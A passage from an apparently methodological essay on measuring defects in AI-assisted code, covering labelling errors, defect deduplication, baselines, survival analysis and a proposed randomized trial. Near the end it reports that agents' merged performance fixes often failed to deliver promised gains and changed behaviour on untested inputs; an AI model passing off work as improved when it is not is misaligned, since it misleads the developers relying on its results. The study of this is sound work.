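Coverage within each repository is also thin. Leith found that the 205 repositories in *SWE-chat* on 21 August 2026 had a median of eight logged sessions, and that 17.6% had only one. In 57% of the repositories, Leith counted no AI-authored commits over the project's lifetime. This is surprising for projects that log agent sessions. A few projects may supply most of the sessions, or Leith may count authorship more strictly than Baumann and colleagues do.

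The dataset has since grown to 707 repositories, but its users are still volunteers, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own codebase. Only 47.7% of sessions could be matched unambiguously to the lines in a commit. If a developer abandons everything the agent produced, the session doesn't appear.

### How labelling errors change the result

Suppose a project has 1,000 commits, half of them AI-assisted. Of the AI-assisted commits, 8% are defective, compared with 5% of the others, so the true ratio is 1.6. Researchers recognize only 100 of the AI-assisted commits, at random, and count the other 400 as human:

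| | Commits | Defective | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Not AI-assisted | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Recognized as AI-assisted | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Everything else | 900 | 57 | 6.3% |

The measured ratio is 8 / 6.3, or about 1.26. The defect rate for the recognized AI-assisted commits is correct, but the 400 unrecognized ones are counted as human and raise that group's rate.

Unlike a search for traces, a style classifier misses little AI code but flags some human code. Which error matters more depends on how common AI-assisted code is. In the next table, the search for traces finds 20% of AI-assisted commits and never flags a human one. The classifier finds 98% but also flags 23% of human commits, which is roughly how the best classifier in *AICD Bench* performed on mixed and human code. The true ratio is always 1.6, and all errors are random.

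| Share of commits that are AI-assisted | Ratio measured from traces | Ratio measured from style |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.56 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| 80% | 1.10 | 1.48 |

When AI use was rare, researchers had good reason to count only commits with explicit traces of it as AI-assisted. As AI use becomes normal, more of the code in the "human" group is AI-assisted too, and a search that finds only a fifth of AI-assisted commits will miss most of the difference between the groups. In principle, this strengthens the case for style classifiers, but only if they work as well on the code under study as they did in testing, and they may be close to useless on unfamiliar code.

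Errors that are not random can reverse a difference as well as shrink it. In the first example, 8 of the 100 recognized commits were defective. If developers who label their AI commits also review them more carefully, perhaps only 4 would be. The "human" group would then have 61 defective commits out of 900, or 6.8%, and the measured ratio would be 0.59. AI-assisted code would appear much safer, although it is riskier. Even a small bias could reverse the result, since 6 defective commits instead of 8 would bring the ratio down to 0.92. With only 100 recognized commits, even a random selection would contain 6 or fewer defective ones more than a quarter of the time.

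The bias can also inflate the measured ratio. Developers investigating a bug may discover that AI wrote the code, while nobody asks who wrote code that works. If this raised the number of defective commits among the 100 recognized ones to 12, the measured ratio would be 2.04. Squash merging could have a similar effect if the projects that squash also review more strictly, because the AI commits that remain visible would come disproportionately from projects with weaker review. Comparing commits within each project would remove most of that bias, but not the bias from developers who label only some of their own AI commits.

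In projects that keep complete edit logs, researchers could measure this bias by comparing the defect rates of AI-assisted commits with a visible trace and those identifiable only from the log. If the two rates were similar, the low recall of trace-based studies would mostly make the measured differences between AI-assisted and other code too small. Researchers could correct for that once they knew roughly how much AI code the traces miss.

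## How to count each defect once

The number of defects in AI-assisted code depends partly on what researchers count as one defect, even with a perfect record of who wrote each line.

Suppose an agent writes the faulty delivery-charge check from the earlier example and pastes it into three files, for a shop's website, phone app and invoices. The consequences might be:

| Unit | What happened | Count |
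|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Customers paid the wrong delivery charge | 200 |
| Report | Support staff filed bug reports | 4 |
| Warning | The checker had no rule for this mistake | 0 |
| Fix | Developers made two repair commits and copied both to an older release | 4 |
| Affected file | Three files contained the check | 3 |
| Underlying cause | The agent wrote one wrong comparison | 1 |

Counting symptoms best measures harm, and counting causes best measures how often the tool makes mistakes. A comparison of AI-assisted and human code can be misleading if a single cause tends to produce more of the counted units in one group than in the other. It is also a mistake to treat 200 symptoms as 200 independent pieces of evidence.

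### What 28,931 issues amount to

The 28,931 correctness issues that Liu and colleagues counted came from only 1,650 commits in 665 repositories, an average of about 17.5 per affected commit and 44 per affected repository. Security issues were less concentrated:

| Unit | Correctness | Security | Correctness ÷ security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 28,931 | 22,687 | 1.28 |
| Commits with at least one | 1,650 | 5,142 | 0.32 |
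| Repositories with at least one | 665 | 1,643 | 0.40 |

Correctness problems are 28% more common than security problems when counted by issue, but security problems are about three times as common as correctness problems when counted by commit.

Most of the correctness issues were undefined names, which Pylint reports each time the code uses them. If an agent forgets to import a library and then uses it 17 times, Pylint reports 17 issues, and adding one import line fixes them all. Leaving aside false alarms and copied commits, the number of separate mistakes must be between 1,650 and 28,931.

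The unit also affects which tool looks worst:

| | Commits with an issue | Issues per commit | Issues per affected commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14.8% | 1.39 | 9 |
| Claude | 11.5% | 1.95 | 17 |
| Cursor | 10.9% | 1.59 | 15 |
| Devin | 9.4% | 0.89 | 9 |
| Copilot | 7.5% | 1.30 | 17 |

Gemini has the highest share of commits with an issue, but Claude has the most issues per commit. Copilot has the lowest share of commits with an issue, and Devin has the fewest issues per commit. None of these figures adjusts for commit size or the kind of work.

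Clustering also makes the totals much less certain than they look. A rough formula for the relative standard error of a total is:

relative error ≈ √(1 + *c*²) / √*K*

Here *K* is the number of independent clusters, and *c* is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. If all 28,931 issues were independent, the error would be about 0.6%. If only the 665 repositories are independent, the error is about 4% when each has the same number of issues. It rises to about 12% when *c* is 3, as it might be if a few repositories supplied most of the issues.

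Suppose a second group of the same size, from other repositories, had 5% more issues. If every issue were independent, that difference would be about six standard errors and would look conclusive. If only the repositories were independent of each other, it would be less than one standard error, even if every repository had the same number of issues.

Researchers can estimate a result's uncertainty with a cluster bootstrap. They repeatedly draw repositories at random, including those without issues, keep each repository's commits together, and recalculate the result each time. The spread of these results shows the uncertainty.

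### How one defect becomes several records

AI tools have made duplicate bug reports more common. Willy Tarreau, who handles reports on the Linux kernel's security list, says the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day by early 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says most of the new reports are correct, but the list now receives duplicates every day, with different people reporting the same bug, which had never happened before. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, a significant share of reports concern bugs that developers have already fixed.

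Automated testing can produce even more repetition. *Detecting DBMS Bugs by Constructing Equivalent Representations of Intermediate Query Results* (2026) describes a tool that looks for inconsistent answers from databases. The tool ran for 24 hours on each of four database systems and generated 2,316 reports. The researchers grouped similar reports and submitted 64 bugs, of which 54 were distinct logic bugs, or about one for every 43 reports.

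An AI tool that searches a codebase more than once can report the same defect several times. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents look for bugs in 20 open-source projects. Ten runs with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave 27,737 findings, but only 7,472 remained after the researchers merged the repeats. Static checkers overlap too, and if two of them flag the same line under different rule names, matching by rule will not merge the warnings.

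One defect can also lead to several pull requests because a developer may fix the bug in one and add tests or documentation in another. In *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) examined 1,051 GitHub issues (bug reports or requests) and the pull requests linked to them. They identified 740 fixes and another 193 accepted pull requests that only made related changes. Counting every accepted pull request as a fix would have raised the total by 26%. The overcount is probably smaller in ordinary data, because they deliberately included extra difficult cases.

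Projects that maintain several releases often copy a fix to each one, and every copy gets its own commit identifier. Git can also calculate an identifier from the content of a change, which reveals exact copies but not those adapted to older code. Forks, which are copies of a whole repository, are easier to handle because they keep the original commit identifiers. Liu and colleagues scanned every branch and describe no step for removing copied commits, so their total may count some issues more than once.

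Paina and colleagues avoided much of this when they compiled a list of bugs that maintainers had fixed. They looked only at each project's main branch, treated each merge as one commit, and kept the earliest fix when two fixes addressed the same bug. The last step removed 44 of 2,501 bugs, but they compared only bugs in the same file, so they would have missed a repair spread over several files.

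### When one commit fixes several defects

Counting fixes can also underestimate the number of bugs. Paina and colleagues used a language model to list the separate bugs in 4,296 bug-fix commits and found 4,763. Counting each commit as one bug would have missed about 10% of them.

Separating the purposes of a mixed commit automatically is still difficult. In *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits*, Koh, Walkinshaw and Shin (2026) tested whether language models could identify which of seven types of change a commit contained, such as a new feature, a fix or documentation. A small model they trained for the task got 10% of the labels wrong, an average of 0.7 of the seven labels per commit, and GPT-4.1 got 16% wrong, an average of 1.1. Koh and colleagues made the test commits by joining real single-purpose ones, which may be easier to separate than changes a developer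 made together.

Even perfect labels would not give the number of defects, because two bug fixes in one commit share the label "fix". *Atomizer* (2026) gives an example from shadow-maint, a project for managing Linux user accounts. One commit removes the keyword "const" from a type and replaces a call to the wrong function. These are separate corrections, but an automated tool might group them because both are fixes.

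Other tools divide the changed code itself into groups. The tool in *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) sometimes divides it too finely, for example by treating formatting as a separate purpose. It also merged two commits that had made nearly identical changes in different files. This was an error according to the answer key, but if both files contained the same copied mistake, a study of defects might reasonably count it once.

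### Matching records to defects

The simplest way to link a report to its fix is to search pull requests for phrases such as "Fixes #123". Mahmud and colleagues estimate that 96.1% of the links this produces are correct, but that it finds only 64.7% of fixes. The phrases can also be misleading. In a project for testing language models, one merged pull request is marked as fixing a report of slowness, but its author writes that it "does not fix the slowness in itself".

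Language models find more of the links. The best models Mahmud and colleagues tested gave the right answer for 92–93% of issues, and Claude Sonnet 5 cost about half a cent per issue. The models differed most on issues where developers had merged a pull request that did not fix the problem. Sonnet recognized 88% of these, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, recognized 53%.

These figures apply to issues with at most one main fix. Mahmud and colleagues excluded 149 of the 1,200 issues they labelled, including 66 that tracked broader work and 23 with several equally important fixes. A study of defects would have to split such issues or count them separately.

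#### Text and stack traces

Duplicate reports are harder to match when people describe the same problem in different words. In *Double Trouble*, a Dalhousie University study of 93,000 reports, existing techniques often missed such pairs. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Duplicate Bug Report Detection*, found that accuracy on old reports was a poor guide to accuracy on recent ones. They also found that a decade-old method based on text similarity beat newer neural networks on most projects. Tools that add large language models typically shortlist the right earlier report for about two thirds of duplicates. That helps a maintainer who checks the list, but it is too unreliable for merging reports automatically.

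Crashes provide more precise evidence because a crashing program often records a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time. According to *GPTrace* (2025), a widely used method converts each trace to a short code and groups crashes with the same code. This method can count one defect as two if the program reaches the faulty function by different routes.

Other methods therefore group traces that are similar but not identical. The top of the trace deserves the most weight. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) cites research showing that when a bug's fix changed a function in the trace, that function was among the top ten entries about 90% of the time. Stack traces don't help with the delivery-charge bug, though, because the program never crashes.

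#### Grouping by cause

Grouping by cause works for any kind of bug, but it needs a clear rule. In *TianoForge*, Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026) count two reports as duplicates only if they describe the same root cause in the same component, and keep them separate when in doubt. Paina and colleagues ask a language model whether fixing the cause of either bug would also fix the other.

In a test with 67 expert-confirmed matches, the model had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 97.6%. This is much better than the results for ordinary bug reports, but the task was easier because every finding came from an automated search and included a description, a code snippet and line numbers, which a customer's complaint would not include.

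Grouping bug reports by matching pairs can combine different bugs even when every match is correct. Suppose report A describes a wrong comparison and a missing check, B describes only the comparison, and C describes only the check. A matches both B and C, but B and C describe different bugs. Paina and colleagues merge all reports connected by matches, which would count these two bugs as one.

Researchers can measure counting errors by having people who don't know which code AI wrote group a sample of records by cause. They should sample whole commits or repositories and examine every issue in each. Liu and colleagues checked 99 individual issues, so their sample can't be used to determine how many shared a cause.

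People can agree closely if the question is narrow enough. Two of Mahmud and colleagues' labellers independently labelled the same 200 issues and agreed on 95.5% of them. Deciding whether something is a bug at all can be harder. A human reviewer rejected 12 of 100 bugs in the list Paina and colleagues compiled from maintainers' fixes, and an AI agent rejected 17, but only six bugs were rejected by both.

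### Unequal splitting

Duplicates bias a comparison if they are more common in one group. Suppose AI-assisted code and human code have 100 defects each. People repair each defect in the human code with one commit, while agents repair each defect in the AI-assisted code with three. Counting every repair commit as a defect would give 300 defects for the AI-assisted code and 100 for the human code.

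| | AI-assisted code | Human code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Fix commits | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Fix commits after removing 80% of repeats | 140 | 100 | 1.4 |

The AI-assisted code still appears to have 40% more defects after deduplication. Using the same method for both groups doesn't prevent this, because the AI group started with more repeats. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines, so if agents tend to split repairs, this would greatly affect the defect count for AI-assisted code.

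Uneven linking can have a similar effect. If agents routinely write "Fixes #123" and people often forget, a study might link 90% of the defects in AI-assisted code to a fix but only 65% of those in human code. If both had the same number of defects, the study would count about 1.4 times as many in the AI-assisted code.

Researchers can avoid counting repeated fixes by recording only whether each original change contained a defect, as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did with pull requests. But the result depends on how developers divide the work into changes. An agent that spreads a task over five commits and makes one mistake has a defect in 20% of its commits, while a person who makes the same mistake in a single commit has a rate of 100%, even though both have one defect per completed task.

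### Copied faults

The agent in the delivery-charge example made one mistake but left it in three files. A study of how often tools make mistakes should count it once, though a study of repair work might count it three times.

Paina and colleagues' rule would probably give three, since fixing the phone app would not fix the website. The rule in *TianoForge* would also count the copies separately if they were in different components. Researchers who want to count mistakes therefore need another rule for copies.

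Counting by harm gives yet another answer. If the agent had put the check in one shared function, the same 200 customers would have paid the wrong charge. The copying would do extra harm only if developers later repaired two copies and missed the third.

Users care most about harm, but it is a poor main measure for comparing AI-assisted and human code. Harm depends on how many people use the software, and one incident can dominate the total. The nearly 120,000 orders that Amazon reportedly lost in March 2026 would outweigh hundreds of smaller bugs in either group.

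The best main count is probably the number of separate mistakes, where a mistake and any copies of it made in the same change count as one. A copy made in a later change could reasonably count as a new defect, because whoever made it had a chance to notice the fault. Researchers can separately report the number of copies per mistake and the harm. If AI tools lead developers to copy more code, as GitClear's figures suggest they might, copies per mistake could rise even if the number of mistakes did not.

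## What AI-assisted code should be compared with

Suppose researchers find 60 separate defects in a company's AI-assisted changes. To judge the tools, they need to know how many defects the same work would have contained without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers compare the changes with other code instead. They also have to choose a unit of exposure and check that people have looked for defects equally hard and for equally long in both sets of code.

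### Four possible baselines

| Baseline | What it holds fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Human code in the same project and period | Codebase, coding standards, users | Tasks, developers, unrecorded AI use |
| The same developer's earlier work | Most of the developer's ability and habits | Tasks, age of the code, anything else that changed over time |
| Matched tasks | The kind of work and, ideally, its difficulty | Anything the matching ignores |
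| Code from before AI tools | The absence of AI assistance | Age of the code, people, libraries, testing |

#### Human code in the same project

Comparing AI-assisted and human code within one project avoids comparing a carefully tested database with a weekend experiment. Pooling all the commits from a shared set of projects doesn't solve this problem. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reversed 1.38% of OpenHands commits and 1.03% of human ones. They suggest that OpenHands does more of its work in new projects, where experimental commits are common. This would explain the gap if new projects made up a larger share of the agent's commits than of the human ones. Comparing each agent commit only with human commits in the same project would rule out this explanation.

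Agents and people may also work on different parts of a project. Xia and Miller infer this because agents made nearly half of the later changes to agent-written lines, even though people made far more commits than agents.

In 2026, the biggest problem with using "human" code as a baseline is that it may itself be AI-assisted. At the software firm that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with the company's AI label rose from near zero to about 90% by April 2026. The other 10% can't show how the firm's developers would work without AI, because some may be unlabelled AI work and the rest may be unusual jobs for which people still prefer not to use it.

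If the "human" developers in a study of coding agents use code completion and chatbots, the study compares agents with lighter forms of AI. This comparison is useful to a team considering a move from code completion to agents, but it can't show whether the team would have fewer defects without AI.

#### The same developer's earlier work

Developers who adopt AI early may differ from their colleagues in many ways. At the same firm, early adopters opened nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers before they used AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared each developer with her own earlier record and used difference-in-differences to remove the trend that everyone shared.

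The weakness of this baseline is that adopting AI can change what a developer works on. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was not statistically significant. Developers' later work was therefore probably more concentrated in newer code. Managers' output rose by about 86%, the most of any group, and some of them had written little code before. If their defect rate changed, the new kind of work could be the reason.

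#### Matched tasks

We want to compare the same work done with and without AI, and matching similar tasks comes closest to that. A randomized trial makes the two groups of tasks similar on average by randomly assigning which ones are done with AI. With existing data, researchers can match tasks only on characteristics they can observe, and each characteristic they add leaves fewer tasks to compare.

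*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects to see how soon developers changed them. Within the same project, developers changed lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code at 0.76 times the rate for human lines. Among lines also merged in the same month, the ratio was 0.96. The difference seems to disappear, but only 128 of the 657 combinations of project and month contained both agent and human pull requests. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.24, so the stricter comparison can't settle whether a difference remains.

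Matching AI-assisted changes with human changes of the same length can be a mistake. If an agent needs 200 lines for a feature that a person would write in 100, the matched changes contain different amounts of finished work.

#### Code from before AI tools

Old code is the only code that researchers can be fairly sure people wrote without AI coding tools. But people have had longer to find its faults, and its authors worked with different libraries and tests. Old code still in use has also had years of repairs, so checking the current version would make its authors look more careful than they were.

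Many projects have little or no code from before they adopted AI to use for comparison. Khosravani and Mockus found that 19 of 28 projects using OpenHands (68%) had adopted the agent within 30 days of the project's creation.

Without a trial, the best baseline is usually human code from the same project and the same months, compared within each type of task. Its main flaw, hidden AI use in the supposedly human code, is serious. Code from before AI tools avoids this problem but differs in so many other ways that it works better as a secondary check.

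### Defects per line, per commit and per feature

AI assistance can lower the number of defects per line and still raise the number per feature. Suppose a team builds ten features by hand and ten similar ones with AI:

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 | 10 |
| Lines of code | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defects | 10 | 15 |
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 10 | 7.5 |
| Defects per feature | 1.0 | 1.5 |

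The AI-assisted code has 25% fewer defects per line but 50% more per feature, because the tool used twice as many lines for the same work. Defects per feature better measures what the team's customers get, while defects per line is more useful to a reviewer deciding how closely to read a piece of code. If AI also helps the team finish many more features each month, customers could encounter more defects even if both rates fell.

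Features are hard to count, so most studies use commits or pull requests, which vary in size. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues found that AI-assisted commits tended to add more lines in more files than human ones. Commits that added only one to five lines were 36% less common among the AI-assisted commits. At the software firm, the median pull request had 66 changed lines with the AI label and 41 without it. If both had the same number of defects per line, the 66-line pull request would have about 1.6 times as many defects as the 41-line one.

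Mao, Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that commits containing AI code changed fewer files and lines than human commits. The results may differ because the studies identified AI code differently. Robbes and colleagues looked for traces of coding agents, while Mao, Zhao and colleagues searched for comments crediting an AI tool, which a developer might add after pasting in a single function.

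Commits are a particularly poor denominator when their number changes, because the share that are bug fixes can rise even if the number of bug fixes doesn't. Fang and colleagues found that this share rose from an average of 9.6% to 16.9% after projects adopted AI agents. The share rose mainly because projects became less active, with average monthly commits falling from 19.2 to 7.7. The mean number of bug-fix commits fell slightly, from 17.3 to 16.1, though the median rose from 0 to 2.

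Comparing lines of code can also mislead, because developers often commit outside libraries and machine-generated files along with their own code. In Rahman and colleagues' data, such files held 34.1% of human lines but only 3.8% of lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Projects regenerate these files in bulk, which counts as a change to every line. With the files included, the share of human lines that developers later changed was 50.3%, up from 30.1% without them, while the share for agents barely changed.

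A few huge changes can also dominate a count of lines. In the same study, a single pull request supplied 41.6% of Devin's lines. Developers changed agent-written lines at 0.83 times the rate for human-written lines when every pull request had equal weight (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). When every line had equal weight, the ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), which was not statistically significant.

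### Who gets which tasks

Some kinds of work go wrong more often than others. Suppose new features are defective 10% of the time and bug fixes 4%, whoever writes them:

| | Group doing mostly fixes | Group doing mostly features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 80% | 40% |
| Features | 20% | 60% |
| Overall defect rate | 5.2% | 7.6% |

The group that does mostly fixes has a defect rate almost a third lower, although both groups do each kind of work equally well.

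The choice of where to look for an agent's work can create this sort of difference. Khosravani and Mockus found that in pull requests, 45% of Devin's work was features and 27% was fixes, while in commits, 21% was features and 46% was fixes. The two samples don't come from matched projects, so differences between the projects may explain some of the contrast. If we apply the invented defect rates and ignore other kinds of work, Devin would have a defect rate of about 7.8% in pull requests and 5.9% in commits, even though it did each kind of task equally well in both.

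A similar bias could affect comparisons between Claude Code and people. In the same projects, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits contained bug-fix words, compared with 41.8% of human commits. If all the other commits were features, the invented rates would give Claude Code a defect rate of 6.7% and people 7.5%, a difference of about a tenth due to task mix alone.

To remove this bias, researchers can compare fixes with fixes and features with features, then average the results using the same mix of tasks for both groups. In the first example, an equal mix gives both groups a rate of 7%. The adjustment sometimes makes little difference. When Rahman and colleagues compared lines only within the same project and task type, the ratio for agents moved from 0.83 to 0.87. But a "fix" can mean correcting a misspelled label or a fault that corrupts payments, so if agents get the easier fixes, a comparison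 by task type will still favour them.

Labels based on keywords can introduce errors that depend on who wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues also classified the commits that later changed lines written by agents and by humans. When they let keywords match parts of words, the security keyword "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commit messages. Testing and security then seemed to account for 29.7% of the commits that changed agent code and 18.8% of those that changed human code. When they matched only whole words, the shares were 3.9% and 3.5%.

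### How long people have had to find defects

Suppose that every change, whoever wrote it, has a 1% chance each month that somebody finds its first defect. After *m* months,

share of changes known to be defective = 1 − 0.99ᵐ

The share of changes found to be defective is 3% after 3 months and 21% after 24 months. A study that compared three-month-old AI-assisted changes with two-year-old human ones would find about seven times the share of defective changes in the human group, even if the two groups were equally good.

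One remedy is to count only defects found within three months of each change. This is fair to both groups, but it discards most of what researchers know about the older code and misses bugs that take longer to appear.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live, makes use of all the follow-up time. Each change contributes the months until somebody finds its first defect or, if nobody has, until the study ends. Statisticians call a change without a known defect "censored", because a defect may still turn up after the study ends. For 1,000 changes in each group, the example gives:

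| | Human changes | AI-assisted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up time | 24 months | 3 months |
| Changes known to be defective | 214 | 30 |
| Total months before a defect or the end of the study | 21,432 | 2,970 |
| First defects found per 100 months | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The rates are the same, as they should be. The ratio of two such rates is called a hazard ratio. Researchers usually estimate it with a Cox model, which allows the rate to change as code ages but assumes the ratio between the groups stays constant.

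Xia and Miller show how much adjusting for code age, project and file type can change a comparison between agent and human code. By the end of their study, 75.8% of agent lines were still unchanged, compared with 65.6% of human lines, so agent code seemed to need less attention. But the agent lines were younger on average and had had less time to change. After adjustment, the hazard ratio for any later change was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), which shows no clear difference. For corrective changes, such as bug fixes and reverts, the ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12), meaning agent lines had the higher rate.

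The two studies are compatible on how soon developers change agent code for any reason, even though Xia and Miller's ratio is 1.11 and Rahman and colleagues' ratio for agents is 0.83. Xia and Miller gave every line equal weight. When Rahman and colleagues did the same, their estimate was 0.91, with a confidence interval that overlaps heavily with Xia and Miller's. Neither ratio measures defects, because developers also change sound code to add features and may leave faulty code unchanged if nobody uses it.

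A single hazard ratio can also hide changes over time. In Rahman and colleagues' study, developers changed agent and human lines at almost the same rate in the first 14 days (a ratio of 1.01), but after 90 days the ratio was 0.65. Part of that later gap may reflect different merge dates, because projects typically merged the pull requests from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code about ten weeks later than the human ones.

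### How hard people look

Equal follow-up time doesn't ensure a fair comparison if people search harder for defects in some periods than in others. AI tools that search for flaws have made such differences more likely, as the surge in Microsoft's security fixes in 2026 suggests. A flaw found this year may be many years old, so a rise in recorded defects doesn't necessarily mean that developers are introducing more of them.

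Suppose AI searches raised the monthly chance of discovering a defect from 1% to 2% at the start of 2026. Within a year of merging, people would find defects in 11% of the human changes merged at the start of 2024 and 22% of the AI-assisted changes merged at the start of 2026. AI assistance would seem to have doubled the defect rate, even though both groups have the same quality and follow-up time.

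Comparing changes merged in the same months avoids this if people search both groups equally hard. Xia and Miller repeated their survival comparison for August 2025 to May 2026, when both agents and people were contributing plenty of code, and found about the same gap as before.

How hard a team looks for defects can still depend on who wrote the code. A team that distrusts agents may scan their work more often than a team that trusts them. Users also find faults sooner in a popular feature than in a rarely used one. Researchers can reduce these differences by running the same search on a random sample of changes from each group, whether or not the team has already checked them.

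### Review before merging

Defects in merged code depend on the reviewers as well as the author. At the firm that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. A developer's later, AI-assisted work might therefore contain more defects than her earlier work, even if the code was just as good when she submitted it. Comparing work from the same month would largely avoid this problem. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-labelled ones were about as likely as others to get a human review.

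Agent and human pull requests may still receive different amounts of scrutiny. In the projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, merged agent pull requests received an average of 2.24 comments, compared with 1.54 for merged human ones. The median was one comment in both groups, so a small number of heavily discussed agent pull requests probably account for most of the difference in averages.

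Whether researchers should adjust for code review depends on their question. To measure how well a tool writes code, they should hold review constant or count the faults before review. But if a team wants to know whether adopting the tool will give its customers more defects, the defects that overstretched reviewers miss are part of the tool's effect, and adjusting for review would hide them.

Review seems to affect how much agent-written code changes after merging. Xia and Miller compared projects by the share of pull requests they merged without review. For each additional 10 percentage points in that share, developers later changed agent-written lines at a rate about 6% higher relative to human-written lines. The result was barely statistically significant, and projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

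Leith knows of no human baseline for mistakes that developers correct before committing, because people's own trial and error normally leaves no record at that stage. Leith found 15 such mistakes in Claude's session transcripts. Only four were in the program itself, eight were in its tests, and in the other three Claude had changed the program correctly but failed to update the tests.

### Severity

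Two groups can have the same number of defects but do very different amounts of harm. For example, the gap that Xia and Miller found in security warnings was much wider for the most severe ones, so reporting only totals would have understated the problem with the agents' own code. Severity made less difference for known vulnerabilities in outside packages, where agents introduced 10% more per line overall and 15% more of the severe ones.

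In CodeRabbit's data, by contrast, the mix of issues was slightly less severe for AI code, though its automated reviewer may have assessed the two groups differently. Researchers can report severe and minor defects separately, so they don't have to decide how many minor defects are as bad as one severe defect.

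## A study design that would answer the question

Random assignment solves the baseline problem better than any matching of existing data, but trials so far have collected little information about defects. A group of software companies could collect more by running a trial with random assignment, edit logs and a year of follow-up.

### Deciding what to estimate

The researchers should choose one main quantity and register it publicly before collecting data, as Borg and colleagues did for their maintainability experiment. A good choice is the number of separate defects found within 12 months of merging, per 100 completed tasks. The count should cover all of a team's code, including code written by hand, to include faults that overstretched reviewers miss.

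AI can also change which tasks people do. In a note, METR distinguishes AI's benefit on old tasks from its benefit on new ones, and finds that the two can differ substantially. The same distinction applies to defects. A team with a good agent may build an internal dashboard that it would never have started by hand, so there is no handmade dashboard to compare it with. Each team should therefore list its planned tasks and rate their difficulty before random assignment. The researchers can then compare defects in the listed tasks and report defects in any extra work separately.

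The study should randomly assign whole teams, because colleagues review and build on each other's code. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, recommends choosing the unit of randomization based on how participants affect one another. The estimate would be more precise if researchers paired teams with similar codebases and past defect rates, then flipped a coin within each pair.

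### Randomizing encouragement

A growing share of developers are unwilling to do half their work without AI, as METR found in its second trial. But a company can leave every team free to use AI and give a random half extra training, reminders and ready-made agent settings. Nobody has to give anything up, so few people have a reason to drop out. Suppose the results are:

| | Usual encouragement | Extra encouragement |
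|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 50% | 70% |
| Defects per 100 tasks | 8.0 | 8.6 |

The encouragement led developers to use AI on 20 more tasks in every 100, and defects rose by 0.6 per 100 tasks. If the whole rise came from those 20 tasks, AI added 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 defects per 100 such tasks.

That calculation needs several assumptions besides random assignment:

- Encouragement affects defects only through AI use on the tasks themselves. A demand to double output would break this assumption, because rushing causes bugs with or without AI. Overloaded reviewers would break it too. If faults they missed in handwritten code account for 0.2 of the 0.6, the effect on the tasks that switched to AI is 0.4 / 0.2, or 2 per 100.
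- Encouragement doesn't make anyone use AI less.
- The logs measure AI use correctly. If they miss a fifth of it in both groups, use will seem to rise from 40% to 56%, and the estimate will grow to 3.75.

The estimate also applies only to the tasks that switched to AI because of the encouragement. Developers would have used AI on half of the tasks anyway, and they did another 30% without it despite the encouragement. AI's effect on either of these groups of tasks could be quite different. The rise of 0.6 needs fewer assumptions because it is the total effect of the encouragement on the teams that received it, including any effect through overloaded reviewers.

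The main practical difficulty is the number of tasks needed. Dividing the difference in defect rates by 0.2 makes the margin of error five times as wide. By the formula used earlier for randomized trials, detecting a rise from 8.0% to 8.6% takes about 33,000 tasks per group. With stronger encouragement, AI use might be 40% in one group and 80% in the other. If the effect per task were the same, defect rates would then be 7.7% and 8.9%, and about 8,300 tasks per group would be enough.

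The trial would need more tasks than that because tasks within a team resemble each other. The guidelines also propose a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new causal claims, which raises the number by about 70%. If similarity within teams also tripled the number, the two groups together would need about 85,000 tasks. The firm that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied handled about 7,000 pull requests a month, so three firms of that size could supply enough tasks in six months if each pull request were a separate task.

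### Randomizing the model

When nearly everyone already uses AI for nearly everything, encouraging people to use it changes little. Researchers can instead randomize which model people use. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests comparing people who use one model with people who use the next, partly because people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI.

METR piloted a version of this design in November 2026 and reported it in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

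A fixed task prevents developers from withholding jobs they would hate to do without the better model. It would also make defects easier to compare, because judges could test every solution against the same requirements. But the pilot's result is about how fast scripts run, and a script can run faster because it no longer does everything it should.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 merged pull requests from real projects in which agents had tried to fix performance problems. Only 18 met the study's standard for delivering the promised improvement, and 14 changed how the software behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Some of those changes may be harmless, but a study that measured only running time would miss the harmful ones.

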